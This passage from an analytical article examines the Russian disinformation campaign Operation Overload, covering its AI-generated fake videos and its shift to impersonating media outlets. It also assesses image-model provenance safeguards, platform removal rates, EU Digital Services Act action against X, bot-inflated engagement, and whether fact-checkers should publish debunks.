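In its review of April to June 2025, ISD found that posts impersonating individuals had fallen by 30 percentage points, to 7% of the total. Posts impersonating media organisations rose from 50% to 70%, with Euronews, the BBC and Deutsche Welle the main targets. English appeared in 96% of posts, up from 69% in the previous quarter.

ISD thinks the operators were trying to produce content faster and more simply. To clone an academic, they had to find a suitable person and clip, then write something that person might say. With a media logo, they could use the same template for any story. If ISD is right, cloning individuals was still too much work for operators who wanted to produce content in volume, even when AI did the hardest part.

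The change also complicates the June 2025 report's description of the campaign as increasingly "multilingual". AI makes it easier to produce a video in ten languages, but by the spring the operators mostly chose not to do so, at least on X.

The operators were not necessarily using less AI. An AI voice can narrate a fake Euronews report as easily as it can imitate a professor, and ISD used AI voiceovers, along with stolen logos, as signs that an account belonged to the operation. Its sample may therefore overstate how common both were. This bias should affect the comparison between quarters less, provided that ISD chose its earlier sample in a similar way.

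The campaign continued to use synthetic video afterwards. The BBC article *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* links the operation to a wave of such videos attacking President Maia Sandu around Moldova's 2025 election. Western researchers told the BBC that they connect videos like these to Kremlin-aligned groups through similarities in style and distribution. These similarities can help identify the campaign even when the video generator is unknown.

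## Whom did the fakes reach, and what did toolmakers and platforms do?

WIRED's July 2025 article on the campaign, by David Gilbert, took most of its figures from the CheckFirst and Reset Tech report. It added interviews and replies from some of the companies whose products the operators had used. Black Forest Labs defended its safeguards, TikTok said it had removed the accounts in question, and X did not comment.

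Outside Russian-language Telegram channels, the fakes seem to have reached few real people. The big exception was a false video about American celebrities that Elon Musk shared in February 2025. X in particular was slow to act against the campaign, but by that spring X, Bluesky and TikTok were removing most of the posts researchers found.

### What Black Forest Labs could control

Black Forest Labs told WIRED that it had several safeguards against misuse, including provenance metadata, a record attached to an image file that shows whether AI made it. The company also said that it shared responsibility for preventing misuse with others, including social media platforms. Atanasova replied that the images her team had reviewed carried no such metadata.

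Both statements can be true, because metadata is attached to the file and is not part of the picture. A screenshot is a new file without the original metadata. Social networks and messaging apps often discard metadata when they compress an upload, and anyone can delete it with free software. Some provenance standards add a digital signature, which exposes changes to the metadata but can't restore it once someone has removed it.

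Some Flux images never carry provenance metadata. In its February 2026 safety statement, Black Forest Labs wrote that it adds this metadata on its own hosted services. For its downloadable models, it only gives developers links to a standard for adding the metadata, so someone who runs Flux on their own computer can leave it out.

The researchers gathered the fakes from social media posts and emails, so many of their copies had probably lost any metadata. The missing metadata is therefore almost no evidence of how the operators used Flux, or of whether the company kept its promise. But the safeguard did not help the people trying to identify the images.

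Metadata that survives is useful only if platforms read it and tell their users. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported on an audit of hundreds of synthetic images and videos. The audit found that platforms frequently failed to label AI content.

The company's other published safeguards, including those in the 2026 statement, mainly concern sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. Cinder, an outside testing firm, used nearly 4,000 prompts to test the company's FLUX.2 models and competing ones for these two kinds of image. FLUX.2 had less than a tenth of the vulnerabilities of other popular downloadable models. This is a good result, but it does not show how the models respond to requests for political fakes.

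The statement lists hate and violence among the things that filters on the hosted services look for. Such filters might stop someone from generating the campaign's riot scenes, but they would have much more trouble with a picture of a politician at a party, which is harmless until someone adds a false caption.

Black Forest Labs also acknowledges that people can run its downloadable models without oversight, and that it can't withdraw every copy if it later discovers a problem. Its point about shared responsibility is largely right for this campaign, because a platform is better placed than the developer of an image model to see fifty accounts posting the same video. The point is also convenient for a company that chose to release models on those terms. No equivalent company could be asked about the cloned voices, because the software used to make them is unknown.

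### Removals on X, Bluesky and TikTok

According to WIRED, the researchers found that Bluesky had suspended 65% of the campaign's accounts, while X had taken "minimal action". They found 13 TikTok accounts whose videos had about 3 million views.

Atanasova and colleagues had made the same complaint about X in June 2024, when they reported that more than half of the 100 X accounts they had linked to the operation were still open. One had apparently belonged to a teenager in Puerto Rico, who stopped posting in 2014. In November 2023 someone used it to send a fake video to other accounts, and in February 2024 it posted another with the CIA's logo. The account was still active in May 2024.

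ISD's two samples from 2025 suggest that X then improved a great deal.

| Platform | What researchers counted | Period of activity | Removed or suspended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 accounts | Up to spring 2024 | Under half | Atanasova and colleagues |
| X | Posts | January to March 2025 | About 20% | ISD |
| X | Posts | April to June 2025 | 73% | ISD |
| Bluesky | Accounts | Up to spring 2025 | 65% | June 2025 report |
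| Bluesky | Posts | April to June 2025 | Over 90% | ISD |
| TikTok | Posts | Late May to June 2025 | Over 90% | ISD |

Timing probably doesn't explain the rise on X from 20% to 73%. ISD published its first-quarter figures in early May, when the posts were one to four months old, and its second-quarter figures in mid-July. X had therefore generally had less time to deal with the second-quarter posts, yet it removed a far larger share of them. The June report's criticism mostly covers the period before this change.

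The two Bluesky figures are also compatible, because suspending an account takes down everything it has posted and platforms tend to catch the busiest accounts first. If 65 of 100 accounts had posted 20 times each and the other 35 had posted three times each, suspending the 65 would remove about 93% of the posts.

ISD's percentages are biased in both directions. They leave out posts that X deleted very quickly, which makes the removal rate look too low. But the analysts identified the operation's accounts partly by their interactions with suspected bots, and platforms look for the same signs. Accounts that behaved less suspiciously may have escaped both the analysts and the platforms, which would make the removal rate look too high.

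ISD suggests that removal rates were higher either because the platforms were investigating the operation more or because it had become predictable enough to trigger their automated systems. TikTok's statement to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre is consistent with either explanation. TikTok wrote that it had already identified a network whose behaviour resembled Matryoshka's and had removed more than 110 accounts. ISD found more than 60 between 26 May and 30 June. The 13 accounts in the June report were therefore probably a small part of the network, although nobody outside TikTok can check TikTok's total without a list of the accounts.

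These figures don't measure how quickly the platforms acted. A platform could remove every post but act too late to prevent most of the views.

### Has X broken the Digital Services Act?

Atanasova and colleagues argue on the report's landing page that X risks breaching the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. They point out that X kept hosting "clearly illegal content" despite earlier warnings about the campaign.

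Under the DSA, a false post is illegal only if it breaks another EU or national law, for example by misusing a trademark. The DSA also requires large platforms to reduce systemic risks, including threats to elections and public debate, even when individual posts are lawful. This broader duty is a better basis for a case against X, but the case would be harder to prove. Regulators would have to show that X's measures were inadequate overall, and the removals in the spring of 2025 would count in X's favour.

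Other evidence is less favourable to X. The Brussels Times' *Musk's platform X defies EU laws, permits 99% of illegal Russian content* reports that X removed only one of 125 posts flagged to it as illegal Russian content and left more than 50 of the other reports unacknowledged. Many of the posts came from Russian state media, diplomats or operations such as Doppelgänger, so the result can't be applied directly to Overload. X may be fairly good at catching bots but very poor at handling legal complaints.

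The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, opened proceedings against X in December 2023. Two years later it fined the company €120 million, its first penalty under the law. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission fined X EUR 120 million for breaching transparency obligations* lists three transparency failures behind the fine: X sold its blue checkmark without meaningful identity checks, kept an inadequate public record of advertisements, and restricted researchers' access to public data.

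None of this concerned Operation Overload. The Commission had also been examining how X dealt with illegal content and information manipulation, and this part of the investigation could eventually cover a campaign like Overload. The Independent (Uganda) reported that it was continuing after the fine. In January 2026, the Commission extended its inquiry into the systems that recommend posts to users and opened a separate investigation into X's chatbot, Grok, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

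The fine may still help people who study such campaigns. X has promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop banning them from collecting it automatically, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026, although the board that advises it on the DSA had judged the plan insufficient overall. X has six months to carry out the plan.

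X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support the company in the case, the Associated Press reported (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

### How much of the audience was real?

In the first quarter of 2025, ISD found that most of the likes and shares on the operation's X posts came from a large network of bots. The clearest sign was that all the engagement on a post came within one minute, shortly after it went online, whereas real users would have come across it at different times. The same network promoted cryptocurrency and pro-China posts, so it was probably one of the outside networks that the operators hired. By the second quarter, another network was reposting once a minute for hours.

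On Bluesky, where ISD detected no bots, the operation's posts averaged less than one like each. This gives some idea of how the fakes did without help from bots.

The reach on TikTok is harder to judge. The 13 accounts had three million views, an average of about 230,000 each, which would be a considerable audience if the views came from real people. The landing page describes the TikTok material as "viral". The broadcaster Euronews (2025) found that fake videos with its branding on TikTok and X, including some about Moldovan migrants and disease, had received thousands of views and likes. Accounts posing as current or former Euronews journalists, including one in the name of a former chief executive, had shared many of them.

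But ISD found that some of the operation's TikTok accounts had more likes than views, and one post had nearly ten times as many likes as views. People normally have to see a video before they can like it, and most viewers don't like what they watch enough to click, so a genuine video should have far more views than likes. When likes outnumber views, automated accounts have almost certainly added likes without watching.

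This proves only that the likes were false, but it makes the views suspect too, because operators who arrange false likes can also arrange false views. False views are cheap. In a test by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, €252 bought 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 inauthentic comments. At that rate, 3 million views would cost less than €3,700. Prices vary between platforms, but the sum would be small for an operation with a full-time staff.

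Engagement was also very uneven. ISD found one account, posing as a Euronews journalist, with nearly 300,000 views, and another, posing as a Reuters journalist, with no engagement. Selective use of bots is the better explanation because of the excess likes, though organic engagement could be uneven too. The 3 million figure is best treated as an upper limit on how often real people watched the videos.

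ISD left Telegram out of its samples because the posts there often seemed to be aimed at Russian speakers. Its finding of limited reach, which Graphika also reported, therefore applies to the campaign's foreign audience. The fakes may have had many more real readers in Russian.

### The USAID video

On 5 February 2025, a video in the style of the American channel E! News spread on X. It claimed that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had paid actors to visit Ukraine and make President Zelenskyy more popular, including $20 million to Angelina Jolie and $4 million to Ben Stiller. At the time, the Trump administration was dismantling the agency, and Musk was attacking it in a series of posts.

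In the Washington Post, Oremus and Jiménez traced how the video spread. According to Darren Linvill of Clemson University, it first went to pro-Russian influencers with real followers. An anonymous right-leaning account with more than 700,000 followers then posted it, and Musk reposted it to his 220 million followers. Donald Trump Jr. also shared it.

E! News told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the video was not authentic (Ahmed, 2025, *No, USAID didn’t pay Hollywood actors millions of dollars to visit Ukraine*). Stiller wrote that he had paid for the trip himself. X users added a correction under the video, but the video was still online three months later.

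ISD put the video's views at more than 4.2 million. The Insider's *Fake video about USAID shutdown shared by Elon Musk*, which used information from Antibot4Navalny, gave more than 13 million for the video and another 12 million for a thread that summarised it. The two figures for the video may differ because ISD counted a single post while Antibot4Navalny added up several copies. Many users must have seen both the video and the thread, so The Insider's combined figure of 25 million views is certainly higher than the number of people reached.

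None of the other 134 items in ISD's first-quarter sample gained much attention from real users. But Joseph Bodnar of ISD told the Post that "if one out of 100 videos gets traction, that's a win" for the campaign.

This argument has some merit, because producing more fakes makes it more likely that one will suit the news of the day. But a success rate can't be calculated from a single hit, and the video's success depended heavily on Musk, who already wanted to believe its claim about an agency he was helping to close. ISD also notes that the operation's more extravagant lies, about assassination plots and paedophilia, rarely influenced real conversations. Doubling the output of those might have achieved very little.

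It is also unclear how many minds the video changed. Many of its viewers probably followed Musk or similar accounts and already distrusted USAID. The video may have given them a new argument for that view.

### Should fact-checkers publish their debunks?

The researchers disagree about how much publicity the campaign should get. On the 2025 landing page, Atanasova and colleagues warn journalists against reporting on isolated fakes and ask them to always explain the wider campaign behind each one. ISD is stricter, recommending reporting on the operation only if it gains notable engagement from real users, changes its tactics, or yields enough data to help platforms and users detect its content.

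Both groups worry that debunks spread the fakes, but their advice would lead to very different amounts of coverage. In ISD's sample from early 2025, only one item in 135 would have qualified for coverage because of its engagement. The 50 or so fakes that Atanasova and colleagues sampled in 2024 led to 250 articles.

CheckFirst treated those articles as evidence that the operation had worked. On the landing page for the 2024 report, Atanasova and colleagues wrote that the operation had "achieved its goals in its first months" and cited "250+ articles of fact-checks or debunks". That count also included news reports and covered only a sample of about a fifth of the fakes collected. The full report says the total for all the fakes would probably be two to three times higher, or 500 to 750 articles. This implies that the fakes outside the sample received much less coverage, perhaps one or two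 articles each instead of five.

These numbers are better evidence that effort was wasted than that debunks helped the Kremlin's message. Atanasova and colleagues argue that extensive coverage makes a false story seem more valid, because people tend to believe claims they have seen several times. But they did not measure how many people read the articles or what those readers believed afterwards. Someone who first sees a story under a headline calling it fake may well end up better informed.

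Naming the wider campaign should help such readers recognise the next fake as well as this one, but it can be difficult to do in time. PolitiFact published its check of the USAID video two days after the video appeared. It quoted Linvill's view that the video had "every indication" of being a Russian fabrication, but did not name Operation Overload. The BBC's *False video claims Hollywood stars were paid by USAID to visit Ukraine* was similarly careful, referring to the "hallmarks" of a Russian operation the BBC had investigated before. A fact-checker who waited for a firm attribution would have missed the period when a correction was most useful.

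ISD's approach has a drawback for the people whose identities the operators steal. A cloned video can harm an academic even if hardly any real people watch it. In its May 2025 study, ISD recommended notifying the impersonated people and organisations so that they could decide how to respond. That seems sensible, because a university can publish a short correction without a dozen newsrooms covering the video.

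Waiting for real engagement also means reacting late, and bots make it harder to tell when real engagement has begun. Fact-checkers need to look at who is sharing a fake and whether the reposts arrive all at once, rather than rely on the view count.

Fact-checkers can still prepare without publishing. According to SEECheck, fact-checkers in Southeast Europe learned to ignore the emails partly by warning one another and sharing examples. A fact-checker who has examined a fake privately can publish a debunk quickly if someone like Musk shares it.

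ISD's threshold therefore seems better for deciding whether to publish a debunk, with exceptions for people who need to clear their names. CheckFirst and Reset Tech's advice is more useful for deciding what the debunk should contain, as long as fact-checkers don't delay an urgent correction to work out which campaign made the fake.
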